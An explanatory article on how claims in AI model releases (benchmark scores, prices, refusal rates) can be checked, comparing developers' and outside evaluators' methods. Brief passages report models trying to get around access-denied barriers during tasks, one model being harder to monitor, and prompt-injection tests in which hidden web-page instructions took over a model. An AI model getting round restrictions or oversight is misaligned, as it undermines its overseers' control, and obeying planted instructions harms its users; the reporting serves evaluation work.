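# Comparing successive AI assistant releases: how benchmark, cost and refusal claims are verified

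## What a model release claims, and what checking each claim requires

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to write prose and code and, with other software, to carry out tasks. Developers improve an assistant mostly by replacing its model with a newer version. In autumn 2026 the leading developers did this every few weeks. Their announcements usually claim that the new version solves more tasks than the old one, costs less, handles harmful requests better, or some combination of these. Developers have usually measured most of these things themselves.

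Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the two versions on 14 benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Four of the rows:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Effort setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% | xhigh for both |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | highest available |
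| OSWorld 2.1, offline set (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | highest available |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% | high for 5.2, highest available for 5.1 |

Anthropic notes under the table that each model ran at its highest available effort, and the Claude models with their safeguards on, unless marked otherwise. There are quite a few exceptions. In the three rows on cybersecurity and protein design, the figures in the Fable columns belong to Mythos, a restricted model related to Fable, and the figures for Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, come from runs without safeguards. On one of the cybersecurity tests, CyScenarioBench, each developer used its own tasks, so the scores in that row are hardly comparable.

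The price claim is simpler. Anthropic cut the rate for a million input tokens from $10 to $8, and the rate for a million output tokens from $50 to $40. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a word or a piece of one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, estimates in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages. The rate for cached input, which the model has already processed, fell from $0.25 to $0.20. A price cut can also apply only to cached input. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic kept the base prices at $10 and $50 but lowered the cached rate by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

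The product page is much vaguer about harmful requests. Anthropic describes its biology and cybersecurity safeguards as "robust" and says that many flagged requests go to a less capable model instead (a fallback). For an earlier version, Fable 5, it announced a change to the biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives", meaning harmless requests wrongly flagged. The page gives no figures for either statement.

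### How a single score comes about

A set of weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, produced the 49.1% score on FrontierCode 2.0. Different products can use the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards around it.

A model only produces text, so to fix a bug it needs a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, passes it the files, and sets limits and retries. Small choices in the harness can plausibly change a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* discloses in a footnote that the company ran its model on FrontierCode 1.1, an older version of the benchmark, with an extra instruction to avoid needless test files and unrelated cleanup, and to aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise the prompt for the test. But FrontierCode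 2.0 scores a patch on whether it is good enough to merge into a real project, and if 1.1 used a similar standard, the instruction came close to giving the model the grading criteria.

Scores also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers and ranges from low to max. Higher effort does not always raise the score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports from Anthropic's own figures that Fable 5.2 at max effort cost $44.70 per FrontierCode task and scored lower than at the cheaper xhigh setting. That is probably why the table has the xhigh result. OpenAI states explicitly that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

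A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on the first attempt, averaged over repeated runs where there are several. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% when allowed up to four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's four-attempt score with GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt score would show an improvement of 19.3 percentage points, when the improvement on first attempts was 32.1.

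The last item is the grader, the program, person or model that decides whether an answer counts. A program can check the answers to some tasks but not office work, where the choice of grading method can change which model wins. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% of the written requirements and Opus 5.5 meets 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 scores higher in head-to-head comparisons of the finished work, 1800 to 1785 on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess).

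Developers report a model's tests and safety results at release in a document called a system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card for Fable 5.2 chapter by chapter, including those on biological threats, cybersecurity, "safeguards and harmlessness" and alignment. System cards can contain mistakes. Two days after releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for that model. One correction changed the effort level behind the model's best result on a test called Vending-Bench from max to high, so anyone who had tried to repeat the result before then would have used the wrong setting.

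### What a checker needs

An outsider can check a capability claim only with the same tasks, settings, model version and grader. The tasks are the easiest to get wrong, because benchmarks keep their names when their contents change. OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 50.9% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, while Anthropic lists the same model at 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0. Because the benchmark changed, the lower score doesn't show that Fable 5.1 got worse.

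Access is the harder problem in practice. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, so most outsiders cannot repeat the cybersecurity tests. A model can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with a new safeguard classifier, a separate program that flags risky requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% at pass@1 on the company's software engineering test, roughly 10 points below its June result. Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, which also flagged harmless coding requests and sent them to an older model.

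A cost claim can be about the list price or about the cost of doing a job. A list price needs almost no checking, since anyone can look it up. Checking that the new version does a job for less money again requires the tasks, along with the number of tokens the model used on each, the share of those tokens that came from the cache, and the price on the day. It also requires the grader, because a lower cost saves nothing if the model fails the task. By the figures Franzen quotes, Fable 5.2 at high effort averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task, while Opus 5.5 at max effort averaged $12.82 with nearly the same score. Opus 5.5 cost more per task even though its list price is half that of Fable 5.2.

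Checking a refusal claim requires two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful set, so the safety figure has to be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Grading takes more judgment than on a programming test, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. The checker also has to test the product with its classifiers running, because the weights alone are not the system that ordinary users get.

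### Three strengths of check

The least demanding check is to recompute a result from what the developer has published. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with proofs of two results on the gaps between prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. A mathematician can check such a proof line by line without access to the model. Checking a benchmark score the same way would require the model's answers and the grader's verdict on each. Often only the score table is public, but readers can still count leads and missing entries. Franzen counts 13 of 15 score lines on which one of the two new Claude models leads, and seven of the 15 have no entry for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Recomputing cannot show whether the developer tried several configurations and published the best.

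Running the same test again is a stronger check. OSWorld, for example, reproduced the Claude scores on the offline part of its benchmark. OpenAI used those scores in its comparison and left out figures from the Fable 5.1 system card, for which Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. Matching figures in two tables do not necessarily mean that the test was run twice. OpenAI and Anthropic both list Fable 5.1 at 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench, and a match to the decimal suggests that one company copied the other's figures or that both took them from a common source. Where their figures differ, a company does not always list the higher score for its own model. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, OpenAI lists its own Astra at 64.6%, while Anthropic lists it 3.5 points higher, at 68.1%.

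The third approach is to measure the same ability with a different test. This is the strongest check on whether a model has become better at the work a buyer cares about, rather than at a particular list of tasks. OpenAI worried that its models had seen the old software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% on ExploitBench to 39.0% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra still scored higher, but its result no longer suggested that the problem was solved. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder. OpenAI also ran both tests itself, so neither result is independent.

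Outside testing often mixes the second and third approaches. Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, and ranks it first. At least three of the nine also appear in Anthropic's table. But Artificial Analysis ran the model at max effort, while Anthropic chose xhigh for FrontierCode, so even on the shared tests it did not exactly repeat Anthropic's evaluation.

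### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

All of this takes time, and in autumn 2026 there was little of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November:

| Model | First release | Index score at release | Effort setting | List price, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 53 (version 4.3.2) | high | $4/$20 |
| Carbon | 28 October | 59 (version 5) | high | $4/$20 |
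| Hydrogen | 12 November | 51, or 54 | high, or xhigh | $1.50/$7.50 |
| Neon | 18 November | 61 | xhigh | $3/$15 |

The score gaps between releases shrank quickly. Argon scored 23 points above Google's previous large model, which was seven months old, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, Carbon scored 9 points above Argon. Three weeks after that, Neon scored 1 point above Carbon, but only at the xhigh effort level. Google introduced that level later than Carbon, with Hydrogen, according to Riley's *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* (2026). With both models at high effort, Neon only matches Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

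The test changed as well. Argon's 53 came from a ten-benchmark version of the index, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. The company replaced it with a nine-benchmark version on 27 October, one day before Carbon appeared. On the new version, Argon scores 50 and its cost per task at standard prices rises from $3.98 to $7.68, based on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google had not raised the price, but the new tasks cost more to run. Something similar seems to have happened on the firm's separate index for coding agents, where Carbon scored 59 in October and 55 in November. Opus 5.5 also lost four points there, which suggests that the index changed rather than the models.

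Comparing the two Fables raises the same problem. OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5.2 has 65 on version 5.0.1. Because the two versions are different tests, the similar scores don't show that two months passed without progress.

Neon's list price is 25% below Carbon's standard price but 50% above the discounted price Google charged for Carbon until the end of November. On launch day, Neon could therefore be accurately described as either cheaper or more expensive than Carbon, depending on which Carbon price was used.

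Outsiders had very little time with each model. Google gave Argon and Carbon first to vetted cybersecurity defenders. By Riley's account, paying developers got Carbon two days before Hydrogen came out, so they had about eight days with it before Neon arrived. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon then replaced Argon in the Gemini app. People who use only the app could no longer run the two side by side. OpenAI also replaced models quickly. In September it replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and by 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after Anthropic had compared Fable 5.2 with the original GPT-6 Astra.

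People who follow these releases hold roughly three positions. Developers defend testing their own models because they have them before anyone else and know how to get good results from them. Outside evaluators would give up some of that advantage to have every model face the same tasks under the same rules. Sceptics doubt that either kind of score shows much about improvement. They disagree about whether the models had already seen the tests, whether a gap of a point or two is real, how much of a gain comes from the settings, what a finished task costs, how to count refusals, and whether the tested system is the one customers get.

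## The developers' case for testing their own models

Developers have to test a model before release, because the results help them decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 after judging that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and tightened its controls on the model even inside the company. Outside testers would have needed early access to supply these results in time.

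Some of the tests also need material that outsiders rarely get. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and used one to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. OpenAI ran Astra on simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can also write a test after training has ended and keep it private, so the model cannot have seen the answers. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions this way. In one, the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, during an office task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Nobody else can repeat a private test, but a model may have seen the answers to a public one during training. Anthropic reports that Mythos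 5.1 scored 91.3% on maths problems drawn from research papers posted in June 2026, but warns that the training data may include some of those papers and that it has not checked.

### How a weak set-up understates a model

Developers also know which harness, tools and settings suit their model. The best evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI reported that it scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The benchmark's public leaderboard listed the same model at 26%.

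*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) traced much of the problem to missing tools. In the leaderboard logs, the model had called a file-editing tool, apply_patch, 860 times, although the harness did not offer it. OpenAI had trained the model with that tool and several others but not published the full set. Mavrin recovered them by prompting gpt-oss-20b, with no tools defined, with text from earlier runs and recording which tools it tried to call. When asked directly, the model listed more than 170 tools, most of them invented, so Mavrin kept only those it also called in practice.

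The message format mattered too. Most software converts the model's own format into a more common one, so Mavrin wrote a harness that skips the conversion. OpenAI's documentation puts the tool definitions in one part of the prompt, but the model used the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved the definitions to another part.

With these changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high effort, against OpenAI's 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, against 53.2%. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, it scored 91.7% with tools, against OpenAI's 90.4%. Without tools it gets only about 72%.

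The close match is not a perfect test of OpenAI's honesty. The 95% confidence interval on the high-effort result runs from 56.2% to 64.8%, so a few points of inflation could have gone unnoticed. Mavrin also knew the target scores while building the harness and, at high effort, restarted tasks that had run out of room for text until the model gave a final answer. Mavrin re-ran only the smaller model, so a poor harness is a likely but untested explanation for the larger model's 36-point gap. To Mavrin's knowledge, this was the first reproduction of the scores with tools, and it came about seven months after the release. OpenAI knew best how to run its model, but it had not told others enough to do the same.

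Small differences in the input can matter just as much with closed models. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, supplied them as images and got 57.9% from Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Both scores are correct, but the lower one is probably more useful to a customer whose documents are scans.

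Safeguards can also lower an outsider's score, as in Mercor's second test of Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when testers ran the model through Anthropic's API, flagged prompts returned a refusal instead of an answer. The testers could count those tasks as failures or use Opus 4.8 as a fallback, but neither choice measures what Fable 5 itself could have done.

### Published scores against outside runs

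If developers routinely inflated their scores, outside tests would produce lower ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It used each developer's best model among those released between 2023 and 2025 that Epoch had tested. Epoch's scores came from standardised runs with large samples.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
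|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch tested the gap for each model and found none larger than chance would explain. The p-values ran from 0.32 to 0.95, above the 0.05 threshold for significance. Epoch concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare". A developer could inflate a GPQA score by having the model answer each question many times and counting the majority answer, but Epoch found no sign of that.

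Mistral had published no GPQA result, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed, which means the score is not really self-reported. Of the other seven published scores, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. This small difference may be due to chance, or developers may get slightly better results from their own models.

Epoch's method could only have caught fairly large inflation, though. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly four to six points for the gap to count as significant. Most of that uncertainty seems to come from the small number of questions. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of it should cancel out, and a question-by-question comparison could have detected smaller gaps.

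Epoch warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks. There is good reason to think it won't hold fully, because multiple-choice questions need hardly any harness, which leaves developers little to tune. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o3 scored well below OpenAI's own figure when Epoch ran it. The study also covers just one model per developer, and all eight are now old.

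Evidence on newer models is more scattered. Anthropic sets some of its results beside those on public leaderboards for Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line:

| Test and model | Anthropic's run | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
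| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |

Anthropic's figure is higher in two rows and lower in two, as we would expect from honest reporting with some noise. Both sets of runs used Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, so the match is weak evidence of how the models would perform in someone else's harness.

### What two system cards disclose

The gpt-oss case suggests that disclosure matters more than honesty, at least to anyone who wants to repeat a score. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later.

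| Item | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Cites a published grading prompt for one research test; prints the list of websites blocked in another | Describes prompts by type and origin |
| Effort setting | Max unless noted | Max for several alignment tests; not given for HealthBench |
| Number of runs | Usually five per task, up to 16 | Up to 15 attempts per scenario in one attack test; not given for HealthBench |
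| Harness | Named for many coding tests | Describes the test environment; gives workplace results with and without the default instruction to ask users for confirmation |
| Grader | Often named, usually an older Claude model | Describes what counts as safe; gives the exact length penalties for HealthBench |
| Excluded tasks | 34 of 200 on ProgramBench, 16 of 1,251 on a legal test | Uses a "subset of the most difficult problems" from one hacking test, size not given |
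| Rival models | Included, mostly with figures from their developers or leaderboards | Compares Astra with earlier OpenAI models |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which put Astra's general benchmark scores on its launch page instead. But in *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz, an outside reader who writes as thezvi, had already called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" next to Anthropic's.

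Some of these details affect how to read a score. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Anthropic dropped the 34 tasks on which the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests, which seems reasonable. It also removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit. Someone who kept the limit and ran all 200 tasks could get a different score even if neither side made a mistake.

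On FrontierCode, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points at higher effort because it made small, unrequested changes to other files. An instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic left it out of the reported runs and kept to the official test. OpenAI did give Astra an extra instruction of this kind, so the two models took the test under different conditions. Readers need both companies' notes to find that out.

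Anthropic also leaves things out. It ran GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, on "an internal harness" that it describes only in outline. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, mention tests they learned from without giving the results. Missing results are a bigger problem than missing settings, because outsiders can't tell whether the published tests are a fair sample of those the company ran.

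### Corrections after release

Developers do correct their own figures. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original runs. In the revised card, Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5.

A reader can check part of this with a calculator. Long answers tend to score better on HealthBench, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on the Professional version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. The penalty is 1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which gives 64.7. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 60.5. The arithmetic is right, but scores from a misconfigured run could have passed this check too. To find the error,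 someone had to check the runs' setup or repeat them.

The change log does not give the old scores or explain what the misconfiguration was. Without a saved copy of the first version, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had made Astra look better or worse than it was. Other entries change how to interpret the results but not the numbers themselves. On 9 September, for example, OpenAI added a warning that a test with no observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

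Anthropic has made both minor and major corrections. For Claude Opus 4.6, it changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it corrected a statement that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It had also trained the model on the public test set, and a chart in the system card showed scores on that set. Anthropic replaced those scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

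The companies deserve credit for publishing such corrections, and a company set on deceiving its customers would hardly have volunteered the one about ARC-AGI-1. But corrections cover only the errors that someone noticed, and they can come late. Buyers had been comparing models with the wrong HealthBench scores for nearly three weeks before OpenAI fixed them.

### The conflict of interest

The obvious objection to developers testing their own models is that they are grading products they sell. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) raises this objection to the launch of Claude Opus 5.5. Maier complains that Anthropic's launch page "answers a question nobody outside the company is in a position to check", but does not accuse the company of dishonesty. For example, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when Anthropic asked it to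 cut load times across a web app, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved. To repeat that test, an outsider would need the app, the prompt and Anthropic's definition of success.

Developers sometimes use their own models as graders. For GDP.pdf, Anthropic replaced the benchmark's usual grader, a Google model, with Claude Opus 4.7. For DRACO, a test of long research reports, it used Claude Opus 4.6 because the original Google grader was no longer available. Anthropic notes that the choice of grader can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. If that holds for Claude as a grader, Anthropic can still compare its own models with each other, but it can't compare their scores with those another company got from a different grader.

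Developers can reasonably point out that they publish results that hurt them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Inflating a score on a public benchmark is also risky, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test.

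Outside companies also run some of the tests that developers cite. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested Fable 5.1 in its own harness. The model scored 73.4% on Cursor's benchmark, 2.9 points above Fable 5, and Anthropic published the result. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could take over Astra. OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

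Outside testing before release is narrower than it may sound. According to Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5, METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, tested the model in advance. METR (2026) had access for ten business days, used five tasks for its capability tests, and worked without pay. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit, and METR approved the final version. It assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess whether the model was well aligned, whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds, or whether the promotional figures on the launch page were accurate.

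## The outside evaluators' case for testing every model the same way

Outside evaluators mostly accept that a developer knows how to get the best score from its own model. But they object that each developer uses a different method, and often changes it between releases, so readers end up comparing methods as well as models.

SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test from the gpt-oss case, has 500 tasks. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, then went back to five for Opus 4.7. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks. Leaving out 23 tasks could by itself change a score, since a model that solved 80% of the 477 but would fail the rest would score 76% on the full set.

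If every model gets the same tasks, harness, prompt and grader, these differences disappear, and any remaining gaps in scores come from the models and from chance. But the same set-up may not suit every model equally. The gpt-oss case suggests a model with unusual behavior can lose many points in someone else's harness. This is less of a problem when comparing two versions from one developer, because a harness that suits the old version badly will probably suit the new one badly too. Uniform testing is therefore better evidence that Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 than that either is better than a Gemini model.

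### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The best-known example of uniform testing is the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the rules for version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 | Panels of three AI judges |
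| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | 657 | 1 | Program |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 15% | 132 | 3 | Tests and GPT-6 Luna |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 | 3 | Tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 15% | 70 | 3 | Tests |
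| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 | The benchmark's own server |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| General | HLE-Diamond (hard academic questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | GPT-5.6 Luna |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. To include it in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Fable 5.2's rating of 1785 becomes 64%, which contributes 9.6 of the model's 65 index points. Opus 5.5's 15-point Elo lead on this test adds only 0.1 points to its index score.

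Artificial Analysis's "identical conditions" are the same rules for every model, but some of those rules let developers influence the settings. It gives models instructions but no worked examples. Unless the developer recommends another value, it sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0 for models that don't reason before answering and to 0.6 for those that do. Reasoning models may write as much as their developer allows, while the others stop at 16,384 tokens.

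Artificial Analysis resends requests that fail for technical reasons, up to 30 times, but does not retry questions the model got wrong. If all 30 requests fail, someone reviews the case by hand, and the company does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. A question that a developer's safeguards always block can still lower the score, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial.

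For the agent tests it mostly uses its own harness, Stirrup, and mini-swe-agent, a small open-source program. With mini-swe-agent, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science at max effort, a little below the 64.6% and 68.1% that OpenAI and Anthropic list. These scores come from only 70 tasks, so I wouldn't put much weight on their order, but using a standard harness evidently did not severely lower the model's score.

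Some choices are harder to defend as neutral. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text of each document and sends it with page images if the model accepts them. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the raw file to the developer's own document reader. Artificial Analysis avoids those readers because it wants to compare models, and the readers are part of the product around the model. A customer who will use the reader may find Surge's number more relevant. On HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions come with an image. Artificial Analysis grades text-only models on all 1,000, which could lower such a model's overall index score by up to 2.7 points.

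Tests with private tasks or held-out answers make up 60% of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). These are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Version 5 was the first in which private tests made up most of the weight. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the tasks for errors.

### Who grades the answers

A model used as a judge may prefer work from its own family. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis therefore splits the grading between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge decides each verdict, and the company balances how often each judge is used, so a biased judge can affect only about a third of the verdicts. The panel does not protect developers without a judge on it, such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi. If all three judges favoured their own families, Kimi would be at a disadvantage against all three families.

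The panel also covers just 15% of the index. A single OpenAI model grades, or helps to grade, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45%. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which leaves little room for subjective judgment. On GDP.pdf, it is given one criterion at a time and isn't told which model wrote the answer. There is more room for subjective judgment on FrontierCode, where the judge applies a rubric to code.

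The results don't suggest a strong bias either. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of those four tests and Muse Wonder Full led GDP.pdf, so no OpenAI model led any of them. This rules out only a bias large enough to decide first place. Artificial Analysis has tested for self-preference directly on a separate legal test, judged by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the maker of Grok, and found "minimal bias".

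### One model at 66, 53 and 49

The version changes that muddied the Gemini 4 comparison moved the Fable scores much further:

| Period in 2026 | Index version | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 4.0 | 64.9 | | |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | | |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | 62 | 66 | |
| September–October | 4.3 | | 53 | |
| October–November | 5.0 | | 49 | |
| November | 5.0.1 | | | 65 |

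These scores are at max effort, except the 60, for which Artificial Analysis gave no effort level. Fable 5 scored 64.9 at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and lost five points a week later when Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

Fable 5.2 scored 65 at max effort, 16 points higher than Fable 5.1 scored on the same tests at the same setting. Fable 5.1 had scored 66 at its launch ten weeks earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but on older tests, so that score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* shows a score of 50 at the top of the page, but that is the xhigh result. The max-effort score is 49.

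The two scores still come from slightly different versions of the evaluation: Fable 5.1's 49 is from version 5.0 and Fable 5.2's 65 is from version 5.0.1. The only change between versions was a regrading of CritPt, which carries 10% of the weight, so it could not have moved any model's score by more than 10 points. At least six points of the 16-point gain must therefore have another cause, and in practice almost all 16 probably do.

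The same model's score fell from 66 to 49 because the tests changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June with nine tests, and none of them survived unchanged into version 5. Some were removed, and others were replaced with harder editions. CritPt, the clearest case, now has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of them. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the remaining 40. If it still solves all of the other 30, it would score about 78% on the full set.

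The score fell in stages, and most of the drop came within weeks of the launch. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists Fable 5.1 at 53 on version 4.3.

Artificial Analysis (2026) explained the first of these changes on 4 September, three days after Fable 5.1 came out. It had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent launches, but some tests had become too easy for the leading models, and it wanted more private tasks "to prevent gaming". Fable 5.1's score of 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows why easy tests were a concern, since a successor could gain at most 8.6 points.

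Still, keeping up with changes to the index is hard. Artificial Analysis released eight new versions between mid-June and November. Raschka keeps an online gallery of model designs with their index scores. On 2 November, six days after version 5 came out, 87 models in the gallery had Artificial Analysis pages, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. A reader who wanted to compare a new release with one of the other 72 had no common score to use.

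### Putting different tests on one scale

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, deals with it by estimating how hard each exam is and how able each pupil is at the same time. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with models in place of pupils. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

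expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point.

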